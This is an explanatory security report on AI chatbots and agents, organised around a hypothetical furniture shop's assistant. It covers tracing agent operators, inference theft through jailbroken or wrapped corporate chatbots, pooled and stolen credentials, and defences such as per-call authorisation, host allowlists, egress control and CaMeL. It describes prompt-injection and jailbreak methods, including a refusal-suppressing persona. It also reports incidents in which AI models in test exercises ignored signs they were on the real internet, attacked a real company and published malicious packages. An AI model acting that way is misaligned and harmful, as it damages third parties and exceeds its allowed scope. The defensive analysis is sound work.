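*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how a victim could find the person responsible for an AI agent's actions. The victim has a log of what the agent did, but the log doesn't identify the account behind the agent. The model provider has the account and the text of the model calls but can't see what the agent did outside those calls, so neither can link the actions to the account alone.

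One example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected an attack by an autonomous agent and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. The companies established who was responsible only when the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, place a marker where the agent will read it. The simplest marker is a unique reference code on a web page. The body gives the code and a narrow time window to the model provider, which searches its logs for a model call containing the code. This search almost always found the right session when nobody was trying to evade it. Because attackers can rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, Chocron and colleagues also developed markers based on a page's subject,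 layout and style, which are harder to remove without making the agent worse at its task.

The furniture shop differs from the paper's main case in two ways. First, the operator in the main case is the party to be found, while the shop is the deputy. A search of the provider's logs would lead only to the shop's account, and the shop would then have to find the conversation in its own records. Second, the simple code should be enough, because the customer doesn't control the software between the web page and the model and so can't strip the code out before the model reads it.

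The shop can make the search easier still by logging each address its fetcher opens, with the time and the chat session. If a stranger then complains about visits at 3:14 in the morning, the shop has almost everything it needs to find the session. Without such a log, the shop may be unable to show that a customer was responsible, and the stranger may reasonably conclude that the shop attacked them or that its software is faulty. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms an outside service with no attacker involved, which would look the same from outside as an attack by a customer.

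Even good records don't always identify a person. The protocol assumes that the provider keeps logs for a limited time, so they may be gone by the time someone complains. If the shop lets people chat without an account, its best evidence is the customer's own network address, which the customer may have hidden by routing traffic through rented home internet connections.

An account can also mislead investigators. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a malware framework that can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys when it needs a model. The provider's records would then lead to another victim's account.

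## How do people get the paid model without paying?

When malware falls back on a victim's OpenAI key, the victim pays for the answers. A hostile user of the furniture shop's assistant can get answers at the shop's expense without stealing a key, because the shop pays its model provider for every reply. People use models at someone else's expense in four main ways: getting a company's chatbot to do unrelated work through its chat window, doing the same through a program that wraps the chatbot, pooling free accounts, and using someone else's key or gateway. Only the first two may need a jailbreak.

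| Route | What the person uses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic requests | A company's chatbot, through its chat window | The company |
| Wrapping an endpoint | The server behind a chatbot, through a program that makes it look like a general model service | Whoever runs the chatbot |
| Pooling free accounts | Free tiers, trials and sign-up credits, spread over many accounts | The model provider or a cloud company |
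| Stolen keys and exposed gateways | Another customer's credentials or server | That customer |

These practices have several names. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also uses the term "inference theft". *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) uses "LLMjacking" mostly to mean the use of exposed or poorly protected model servers. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only free access that people repackage. Adding up the counts from these sources would be meaningless because they measure different things.

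Unlocking a feature that the application sells is different from inference theft. Suppose the shop charges $10 for a room plan, and a customer talks the assistant into producing one for free. The shop loses a sale, and the few cents it pays for the model hardly matter. The shop can prevent this by having its code check for payment before it runs the planner. Sometimes it can also refuse afterwards. In December 2023 a man got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1, a story retold in CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026). The dealership didn't honour the deal. The shop can't refuse inference theft afterwards, because the person already has the reply they came for.

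### Unrelated work for a narrow chatbot

The simplest way to use the shop's model for free is to open the chat window and ask for a Python function. Zhang and colleagues found that many developers never rule out such requests, so the customer often doesn't need a jailbreak. If the developer has ruled them out, the customer has to write a prompt that overrides the shop's instruction.

In early March 2026, a user of the social network X posted a "pro tip" about using Anthropic's Claude for free through Amazon's customer support. CX Foundation reported on 24 March that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still answering off-topic requests.

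People who use a jailbroken application as a free model get a worse service than the model provider's own customers. The operator chose the model, which may be small and cheap, and the application may put its standing instructions and a few unrelated retrieved passages before every question. One person typing questions by hand also can't add much to the operator's bill.

### From burrito orders to a coding tool

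The American restaurant chain Chipotle launched a chatbot called Pepper in 2020 to take orders. In March 2026 developers noticed that it would also answer complex coding questions and write Python, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*. CX Foundation reported that Chipotle had blocked off-topic conversations with the bot by 24 March.

A developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with its server and built a program, which he called "free inference via fast food", on top of that server. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, took OpenCode, a popular open-source coding assistant, made Pepper its built-in model, added Chipotle's brand colours and released the result as Chipotlai Max. This let programmers use the restaurant's chatbot through an ordinary coding tool.

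Chipotle then changed its product again, and this time the change cut off the coding tool, Gizmodo reported on 4 June. A day later, *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted the project's page, which described Pepper as "still live", but that description may have been out of date.

It isn't clear why the March fix didn't prevent a second round. Chipotle may have changed the chat page without changing the server behind it, or the new limits may have been easy to bypass in conversation. It is also unclear whether Pepper's original instructions ruled out coding questions. If they didn't, the March episode may not have been the simple case of jailbreaking that CX Foundation describes.

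No one has published what this cost Chipotle. CX Foundation warned that the company had risked spending significant funds on the tokens that model providers charge for. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor Gizmodo interviewed, thought Chipotle's costs were not meaningfully affected. Pepper runs on Amelia, conversation software from IPsoft. None of these accounts identifies the language model that wrote the Python or how Chipotle pays for it.

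Dezendorf said the project "started as a joke", but its page invited others to do the same to more companies. Downes lists Home Depot, Sephora and IKEA among the targets. There is little sign that the invitation produced more such projects. A November 2026 list by Hou and colleagues of 64 services that open-source projects repackage includes Pepper but none of those retailers.

### Wrapping a chatbot's endpoint

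Soltan's program belongs to the second route. Most coding tools send requests in one of a few standard formats, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but a shop's chatbot uses its own. An adapter is a program that translates between the two. Each chatbot needs its own adapter, but once someone has written it, any standard tool can use the chatbot as if it were a general model service.

The furniture shop's assistant then works as a proxy to its model provider. The people using the proxy never visit the shop's website. They connect to the adapter, which may not require a login, and the shop receives only what the adapter sends. Vercel points out that a check run only at the start of a visit doesn't prevent this, because the adapter can pass it once and then relay thousands of requests.

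Writing an adapter doesn't involve a jailbreak, but if the bot will only discuss furniture, the adapter's users face the same restriction as a customer typing into the chat window. Vercel considers support bots with fixed instructions less exposed than "playgrounds", test pages where visitors can choose the model and write the whole prompt. It also says attackers have learned to bypass fixed instructions cheaply enough to resell access at a profit, but it gives no example of this happening with a strict bot.

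### The attack on Vercel's documentation chatbot

Vercel runs a chatbot that answers questions about its documentation, much like the furniture shop's assistant. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the bot rose to about ten times its normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. The requests came through residential proxies, which are other people's home internet connections, so a limit on requests per address could do little to stop them. Vercel estimates that traffic at that rate would cost over $10,000 a day.

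The bot used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and each request was cheap:

1,300 × 60 × 24 = 1,872,000 requests a day

$10,000 ÷ 1,872,000 ≈ $0.0053, or about half a cent per request

In the same article, Vercel says a single prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2, nearly 400 times the cost of a request in its own incident. The $2 figure may be fair for a coding agent working through a long task, but it's a poor guide to what a thief can take from a documentation bot.

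The $10,000 is also a peak rate, not a total. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days. At half a cent each, they would have cost between about $1,000 and $5,000 if all had reached the model, and many didn't. BotID, Vercel's bot detector, blocked more than ten thousand in the first minutes, and traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. Vercel sells BotID and recommends it in the article as the defence, so its account of the danger is partly an advertisement, but the incident happened on its own systems, where it could count the requests.

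Vercel thinks resellers can make good money even at 5% to 10% of the list price. If the attacker had kept up the peak rate of $10,000 worth of answers a day and sold them all at those prices, the sales would have brought in $500 to $1,000 a day, minus the cost of the residential proxies. Vercel doesn't report finding anyone who sold these answers.

A slower thief might be a bigger threat to a small business. At the same price per request, an adapter that sent only ten requests a minute would cost the business about $77 a day, or $2,300 a month, without causing a spike on any chart.

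### 513 projects for repackaging free access

Chipotlai Max is one of many such programs, and Hou and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to count them. They looked for open-source projects that meet three conditions:

- The project gets free answers from a product meant for people to use directly, such as a chat website or a coding tool.
- It offers an interface of its own to which other programs can send requests.
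- A request to that interface produces an answer from the product and returns it to the program that asked.

The study leaves out projects that rely solely on paid subscriptions, model providers' paid APIs, or models running on the user's own computer, so it doesn't measure the use of stolen API keys or the resale of paid accounts.

The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub and collected 5,032 candidate projects. They used a language model to trace what each program did with a request, then manually checked every project that passed this step. They merged these with an earlier hand-picked set, for a total of 513 projects. They also checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 90 more.

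The study traced 1,588 inference paths from the 513 projects to 64 services. A path is the chain from a project's interface, through its code, to a particular service and back. Many paths differ only in small details, and grouping similar ones reduces the count to 682.

On 83.2% of the paths, the project's code sends the request that the product's website or app would normally send. Another 14% go through a web browser that the project controls, and the rest go through the product's desktop or command-line software. Changing only the chat page, such as by hiding a button or shortening the text box, will therefore not affect most of these projects.

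Much of the remaining code lets other software use a chat product. On half the paths, the project rebuilds the prompt or the conversation so that the product will accept it. On 210 paths, it imitates tool calls by converting the model's text into the structured form a coding tool expects.

Of the 513 repositories, 93.0% were created in 2026, including 78 in August, 91 in September and 84 in October. The growth is probably real, but the percentage overstates it because 283 of the repositories contain work from before they were created. Some are copies. The count also leaves out older projects that their owners or GitHub had removed.

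Most of the projects have hardly any audience. The median project has one GitHub star, while the ten most popular have 89% of all the stars. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month they were created, 110 had no further changes in that time. The study examined code, not traffic, so it can't show how many answers anyone obtained.

The list of services matters more to the furniture shop than the total. DeepSeek's website is the most common source, with 105 projects, followed by the websites of Google's Gemini (86), Alibaba's Qwen (57) and ChatGPT (37). Nearly all the others are also general assistants and coding tools, and Chipotle's bot is an unusual exception. People who want a free model mostly go to companies that offer capable models for free.

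### Pooling free accounts

The third route exists because those companies limit how much each user gets. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon's cloud business, gives each free account 50 credits a month, so someone with 20 accounts and a program that switches between them has 1,000. Hou and colleagues found code for choosing or rotating accounts on 304 paths, or 19.1%. Each request passes the service's checks because it comes from a valid account with credit left, even though the combined use exceeds the limit for one user.

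Some services don't require an account. One project in the study uses the free access ChatGPT gives visitors who haven't signed in.

Pooling has grown into a business. Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, published in August 2026 by a company that sells login software, describes a service called Poison Claude. Amazon was offering new cloud customers $100 in credits, which they could spend on Claude models. Poison Claude said on its website that it pooled such accounts and charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price. A page its operators had left open gave its user count as 881.

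Another service, Ecomagent, claims to run on the credits that AI companies give to start-ups. Google offers up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic up to $100,000. An example response in Ecomagent's documentation had a mark suggesting that it came from Google's cloud, but the replies Okta received when it tested the service did not. Ecomagent may have changed where it gets its model access, or its claim about the credits may be false.

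Some of the accounts come from mass sign-ups for free trials and credits. One AI video company that offers a free trial received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. Hou and colleagues cite two more industry reports. In one, attackers created thousands of accounts at the coding company Kilo Code to claim free credits, then sold the accounts or the access. In the other, the payments company Stripe suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

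None of this applies to the furniture shop as long as its assistant is open to everyone. If the shop gave each registered customer twenty free questions a day, it would have the same problem as Kiro, because a customer could register forty times to get more.

### Stolen keys

Stealing a paying customer's credentials gives better access than any of these methods. The shop's program holds an API key, a secret code that the model provider uses to decide whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests directly to the provider from any computer the provider will accept. These requests never pass through the shop's software, so the shop's system prompt, retrieved documents and message limits don't apply. The requests don't appear in the shop's chat logs either, so the shop may first learn of the theft from its bill.

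Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions three recent cases of AI theft. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, a software architect was left with a $25,000 bill, and a company that tests AI lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key. Okta adds that some providers now detect such abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

Thieves also take session tokens, the data that keeps a browser logged in. Infostealer malware copies these tokens from infected computers. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, a report on Okta's research, explains that a valid token lets the thief into the victim's paid account without a password or a second login step. Okta analysed a 7-gigabyte collection of stolen data that someone published on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. Sellers there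 offer bulk discounts and money-back guarantees.

Gizmodo names Poison Claude among the marketplaces for this kind of access. However, Okta had earlier traced that service's supply to bonus credits on accounts it had bought. The difference matters when deciding what to defend, because the victim of a stolen login gets the bill, while the company that gave away the credit bears the cost of a fake sign-up.

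An attacker might also get the key from the shop's own assistant, through a tool that runs code or a flaw like the one in Strands Agents that could leak a database key.

### Exposed gateways

Companies that use several models often put a gateway in front of them, a program that holds the keys for each provider and passes on requests from the company's own software. If the gateway is open to the internet and doesn't require a login, a stranger can use the models at the company's expense without seeing a key.

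In January 2026 two security companies published evidence that people were searching for such gateways. Both had set up honeypots, as Sysdig did with LMDeploy. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a search that began on 28 December 2025. In eleven days, two network addresses opened 80,469 sessions and tried more than 73 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", and another asked how many states the United States has. The sender could learn from an answer that the server worked and which model was behind it.

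GreyNoise concludes that a professional was building a list of targets. Both addresses' long record of attempts to exploit other software supports that view, but GreyNoise doesn't report that anyone used the list. Its honeypots also recorded attempts to exploit server-side request forgery over the same winter, which it attributes to security researchers or bug bounty hunters, so not all of the 91,403 sessions it counted came from people trying to use models without paying.

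Cohen and Fogel, of Pillar Security, which sells protection against these attacks, recorded 35,000 sessions on their own honeypots and propose an explanation of what the lists are for. They say automated scanners find exposed servers, a second set of machines tests them, usually two to eight hours later, and an online marketplace sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. They tie the testing to the marketplace through shared infrastructure. The targets they list include customer-support and sales bots that lack a login or a limit on requests, so a furniture shop's bot could well be on a list.

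The two reports may describe some of the same activity. One of the two addresses in GreyNoise's report, the source of 30,514 sessions, falls within the range that Cohen and Fogel advise companies to block because of the marketplace. If the same people were behind the sessions and the marketplace, the target list GreyNoise described had a commercial purpose. But a hosting company can rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, so the match doesn't prove a connection.

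Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three separate operators used the company's decoy servers to power offensive tools between March and May 2026. Two of them ran programs that automatically test systems for weaknesses. The third ran a coding agent with a persona designed to suppress the model's refusals. That persona is a jailbreak, but it played no part in getting free access to the model, which the operator already had.

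If these had been a real company's gateway, its model provider would have seen that company's account working on attacks. Inference theft can therefore also provide origin masking, because the provider sees a paying customer's name instead of the attacker's.

### What stolen access sells for

Resale prices in these reports vary widely. A thief who takes $10,000 worth of answers could sell them for $500 to $1,000 at the prices Vercel describes, up to $1,500 at Poison Claude's prices, and $4,000 to $6,000 at those of the marketplace Cohen and Fogel studied. The sellers have different sources of supply, and there is no public record of how much any of them sold.

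Even at the highest of these prices, the victim loses more than the thief earns. At Vercel's prices, the victim loses $10 to $20 for every dollar the thief takes in. The trade survives because the victim bears the loss, so sellers can profit at prices no honest company could match.

Buyers have reasons besides cost. People in China often can't get direct access to leading American models, and Okta found that Chinese-language services appeared to be more numerous and much larger than English-language ones. Others want to pay in cryptocurrency or hide their identity from the model provider. These buyers want a particular model, so it would be hard to sell them answers from a support bot that runs on a small model and has instructions about furniture.

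Buyers also take risks. The reseller can read every prompt and may sell what it learns. It can advertise an expensive model and deliver a cheap one, which a buyer may not notice. Access can also stop without warning when a provider closes the accounts the reseller uses.

### Is it illegal?

When Chipotlai Max became popular, some people online suggested that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought that highly unlikely, because Pepper was free for anyone to use. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, compared it to taking too many free samples at Costco, and noted that nobody had guessed a password or done anything else normally associated with criminal hacking.

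Chipotle might have a better case under its terms of use, which forbid people to alter its services except as needed to use them for their intended purpose. Lev-Aritz agreed that rerouting a support bot into a coding tool has nothing to do with customer support. She also thought damages would be hard to quantify when the service is free.

She saw the main legal danger in the instructions for copying the project. By inviting others to do the same to more chatbots and recording their contributions, Dezendorf had documented his intent, which could help a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after all. Each new target would also give another company a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo, "It's definitely not legal." No court has ruled on this case, and Chipotle had not sued by the time of the article.

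Providers' terms are much less ambiguous than the criminal law. Hou and colleagues obtained terms for 62 of their 64 services, and 58 of these explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices they examined. Counting partial restrictions, 57 services limit automated access and 50 limit passing the service on to others. Only 35 address the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims on free offers, which pooling depends on. Chipotle's terms prohibit passing the service on.

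Someone who breaches the terms can lose their account or face a civil claim, but the breach isn't automatically a crime. The figure of 58 describes the services, not the 513 projects. The researchers selected projects by what their code can do, and whether a project breaks the rules depends on which service it uses and how.

DeMarco's reasoning doesn't carry over to the fourth route. Someone who uses a stolen key or session token is using another person's credential, so the comparison to free samples is no longer fair. An open gateway is harder to classify. Like Pepper, it requires no password, but Chipotle put Pepper on a public page for anyone to use, while a company that forgets to lock its gateway hasn't offered it to the public.

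## What limits the reach of an application that has been taken over?

Even if a customer's jailbreak makes the furniture shop's model write any tool call the customer asks for, the shop can limit the damage, because its code, its network and the system that receives the call can each reject it.

### Checking every call

Many developers control an agent by choosing which tools its model can call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating. Per-call authorisation instead decides whether to allow a particular call with the values it contains. With capability gating alone, a refund tool accepts any well-formed amount and account number that the model supplies.

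Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three toolkits limit which tools the model can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy unless developers add that check. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, a checking program from the same paper, rejected the identical call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

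ScopeGate also rejects tools that the policy doesn't mention, amounts above a ceiling, and any call that crashes the check. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a language model that saw the reason for each refusal and could try again. But ordinary code can have bugs, and an early version accepted a payment of "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results, because that value never counts as greater than the ceiling.

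The operator has to write the policy and keep it where the model can't change it. If the model could add an account to the list, so could an attacker who jailbroke the model. TicketOracle's list of permitted addresses had a similar weakness because it was only text in the prompt.

These checks matter more when an operator chooses a cheaper model. In related tests, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions in the material that models read. The 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

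### Replacing the general tools

The simplest way to protect the staff-only stock page is to replace the fetcher that accepts any address with one that accepts only a product number. A jailbroken model can then request the instructions for the wrong table, but it can't direct a request to the stock system. The customer could still make the shop request one manufacturer's page repeatedly, but the shop can prevent this by keeping a copy of the page.

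The shop can narrow its database tool in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the developer write the query in advance and leave blanks for the model to fill in. If the model has to write whole queries, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only account, a list of permitted tables, and a check that rejects destructive commands. A hostile customer could still read everything in the permitted tables, so those tables shouldn't include other people's orders.

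The code should also tie each credential to one destination, so that the model can't send the database credential to another server, as it could in Strands Agents. A tool that only reads manufacturers' public pages needs no credentials.

A harmless-looking tool may do more than its name suggests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of the standard `find` command, which locates files but can also run programs on them. They recommend giving the agent a search tool that can only search.

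### Lists of allowed hosts

The shop may want a more flexible fetcher, perhaps because manufacturers keep moving their instructions around. The model can then supply the address, and the code can compare it with a list of manufacturers' websites. The code has to check where the request will really go:

1. It puts the address into a standard form, rejects anything that isn't an ordinary web address, and looks for the host name on the list.
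2. It looks up the numerical address behind that name and rejects it if it belongs to the private network or to the fetcher's own machine.
3. It connects to that same numerical address without looking up the name again, because whoever controls a domain name can change the answer between two lookups.
4. If the website replies with a redirect, the code starts again at step 1 with the new address.

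A list of allowed hosts is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the developer doesn't have to foresee every way of writing an internal address. The developers of the MCP Registry tried to block private addresses and missed some.

The customer can still use anything that the allowed sites offer, which may be more than the operator expects. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes coding tasks in which agents could download published software from a public service, including later versions of the project they were working on, which might contain the solution. Similarly, if a manufacturer's site has a public forum, a customer could post instructions there and ask the assistant to read them.

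### The network boundary

Checks in the fetcher's code restrict only the fetcher's requests. A tool that runs code on the same machine can open its own connections, so the shop also needs to control outbound traffic at the network level.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a security design for agents that blocks every connection by default, then allows DNS, a gateway for tool calls, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The list identifies hosts by name because the IP addresses of outside services change. Machines that run model-written code usually get no outside access.

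*Avalon-M1* uses a more precise filter. Its proxy examines each request inside the encrypted connection, so a rule can depend on the page and the type of request as well as the host. The furniture shop could then allow only GET requests for manufacturers' instruction pages.

The shop would do best to put the fetcher on a separate machine with no route to the stock system or the order database. That machine needs no service account, so an attacker could not get credentials from its metadata service. The main program needs an account to read the document store, so on Amazon's cloud the shop should require the second version of the metadata service on the main program's machine and limit the account to documents the public may see.

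Under these rules, the customer can still reach whatever the assistant needs for its job. *Kairos* (2026), another security design for agents, notes that isolation limits where an agent's actions can reach but not what it does with the access it has. The shop's main program must contact the order database, and a network rule can't distinguish a request for the customer's own order from a request for a neighbour's. The program must also contact the model provider, so egress control can't prevent inference theft.

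Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a missing network boundary led to real intrusions without any jailbreak. In cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

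In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic wrote that it believed the intended isolation would have prevented all four. But it also revised its earlier view that these were mainly operational failures. In its later analysis, it found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and it concluded that models should behave properly even when other protections fail. These models had been instructed to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so the incidents are a poor guide to how a shop assistant would behave. They do illustrate that a model can still have internet access after being told it has none.

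Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a routine that could catch such a mistake. Before an agent starts, a program tries the forbidden connections and several ways around the restrictions, and confirms that permitted actions still work. If a required test fails, the researchers discard the machine and start a fresh one. The furniture shop could try to open the stock page from the fetcher's machine after every network change and raise an alarm if the page loads.

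### The customer's own rights

A neighbour's order needs a different kind of protection, because the assistant has a legitimate reason to use the database that contains it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem with a set *R*, which lists who may access what. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*

Suppose an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The assistant has access to the personnel database, but the employee has no right to see it. The remedy is to allow the request only if both the employee and the assistant have permission to access the database. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise recommend that an agent's permissions never exceed its user's, and that developers reduce them further where they can.

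In the shop, an order lookup tied to the customer's login already follows this rule. A visitor who hasn't logged in can see only public information. No customer is allowed to see the stock page, so a request made with a customer's rights fails even if it reaches the stock system.

Before document search passes anything to the model, it should filter out documents the user isn't allowed to read, because a jailbroken model may repeat whatever it receives. Ammann and colleagues explain that limiting documents by user requires a reliable login system and a record of who may read each document.

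*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking at every tool call whether the person behind the request is allowed to do what the call does, because a valid credential proves only which program is calling. The paper also identifies limiting the combined effect of many calls as a largely unsolved problem. For instance, a customer who is allowed to look up any price could copy the whole catalogue one price at a time.

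Per-user checks also don't block actions that every user is allowed to take. Any customer may visit a public website or chat with the assistant, so these checks prevent neither origin masking nor inference theft.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues went further in June 2025 and proposed ways to arrange the whole application. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns:

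- Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed set of actions and doesn't see their results.
- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools.
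- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools.
- Context-minimisation: the application removes the user's message before the model writes its final reply, so the message can't influence that reply.

Most of these patterns keep instructions in documents from changing what the agent does, but they are much less effective against instructions from the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute doesn't stop an injection in the user's own prompt. For example, if the customer asks for the stock page, the agent will plan to fetch it.

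A planted document can sometimes defeat that pattern too. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks that place a conditional instruction in the conversation, such as one that takes effect when the user says thanks. The current plan doesn't change, but the instruction is still in the conversation when the model plans its next turn.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a filter for off-topic questions and two of the six patterns, action-selector and context-minimisation, for their own example of a furniture retailer. In their action-selector, developers list the requests that an honest customer might make. The application compares each message with the list, for example by cosine similarity, and carries out the matching request. Someone who manipulates the comparison can only trigger another request from the list.

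This is strong protection against a hostile customer, provided that no listed action accepts free text such as a web address. The customer can't reach the stock system or send traffic from the shop to a third party. Inference theft is also nearly pointless, because the customer receives a prepared result instead of an essay or a Python function.

Context-minimisation helps much less with network access, because the application removes the customer's message only after making the tool call. If that call fetched the stock page, the model would still present the page, even though the question had been removed. The pattern is better suited to the researchers' other example, in which a customer tries to get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a large discount.

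### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines a planning model that writes code with a policy check on each tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out the tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
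3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the call, its values and their labels, then allows or rejects it.

Suppose an honest customer asks how to attach a table leg. The program fetches the manufacturer's page and has the quarantined model pick out the relevant steps. If someone has hidden an instruction on the page to cancel the customer's orders, the quarantined model can't carry it out, and the program has no step that cancels orders.

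If the customer is the attacker and asks for the stock page, the privileged model writes a program that fetches it, and the interpreter runs the program as written. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists this assumption as a gap in CaMeL's protection.

The policy then determines whether the fetch succeeds. Nikolaou and colleagues rank fixed values in the program as most trusted, followed by values from the user's query, which rank above anything from an outside tool. A policy that rejects addresses from untrusted sources would therefore accept an internal address that the customer typed, while a policy that accepts only manufacturers' websites would reject it. The shop could label everything a customer types as untrusted, but then a policy that rejects untrusted values would also reject an honest customer's order number.

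Splitting the work among several agents creates another problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, with each using CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent copied the database text into its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email.

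The new version of CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new version. The tests ran with all security policies turned off, so the figures measure only how well CaMeL separates the user's instructions from outside data. If a customer types the attack as an instruction, CaMeL treats it as trusted. If the shop used several agents, its code would have to pass the customer's identity along with each request, so that an order agent didn't treat the coordinating agent as a user with wider rights.

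### Hostile documents and hostile users

Many defences share CaMeL's trust in the user. *Kairos* assumes that the attacker can't influence the user or the task. *AttriGuard* (2026), which tries to identify what caused each tool call, assumes that the attacker can't alter the user's input. It also excludes cases where the user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

That trust is misplaced when the customer is the attacker, but several of these designs can still help because they also include checks that don't depend on what the user wants.

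| Design | What it trusts | What still limits a hostile customer |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The operator's list of actions | The list |
| Plan-then-execute | The user's request | Very little |
| CaMeL | The user's request, the system prompt and some tools | Policies on destinations and customer identity |
| *Kairos* | The user, the operator and the host machine | Isolation and the operator's policy |
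| *AttriGuard* | The user's request and the system prompt | Very little |
| ScopeGate | The operator's policy and the application's code | Limits on the values in each call |

Mellafe Zuvic designed ScopeGate to defend against hostile documents, but its checks work the same way whatever made the model write a bad call. The operator still has to choose the right limits. A merchant with one payout account can use the same list for every conversation. The furniture shop needs a list that changes with the login, because a single list of all valid order numbers would let one customer cancel another's order.

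*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect permissions, separates what the user is allowed to do from how trustworthy a document is. It provides a list of the user's permissions and labels showing each document's source. One group of tests compares cases where the instruction always comes from a verified colleague and only the user's permissions change. The document's label is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the agent should act.

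Separating documents from instructions still has some value against a hostile customer. It keeps the assistant from following instructions on a page that the customer has published and asked it to read. The customer then has to put the request in the chat, where the shop can at least record it and link it to a session.

### What the controls cost

Every restriction removes something an honest customer might want. A fetcher that accepts only product numbers can't help someone who bought a second-hand table from another shop. An action-selector rejects any reasonable request its developers didn't foresee.

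Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces performance. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's score as 67%. The two figures may come from different versions of the original paper. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

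CaMeL can also make a chatbot slower and more expensive to run, because it may need several model calls where an ordinary assistant needs one. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds, though they used response times for GPT-4, a much older model.

Lists of allowed hosts need regular maintenance. *Permission Denied* uses one fixed list of 205 domains for all coding-agent tasks. The furniture shop's list would be shorter, but it would break whenever a manufacturer moved its instructions to a new domain. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy has a mode that records what a rule would block without blocking it, so an operator can find such mistakes before they affect customers. Tallam and Miller also warn that large organisations with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policy rules.

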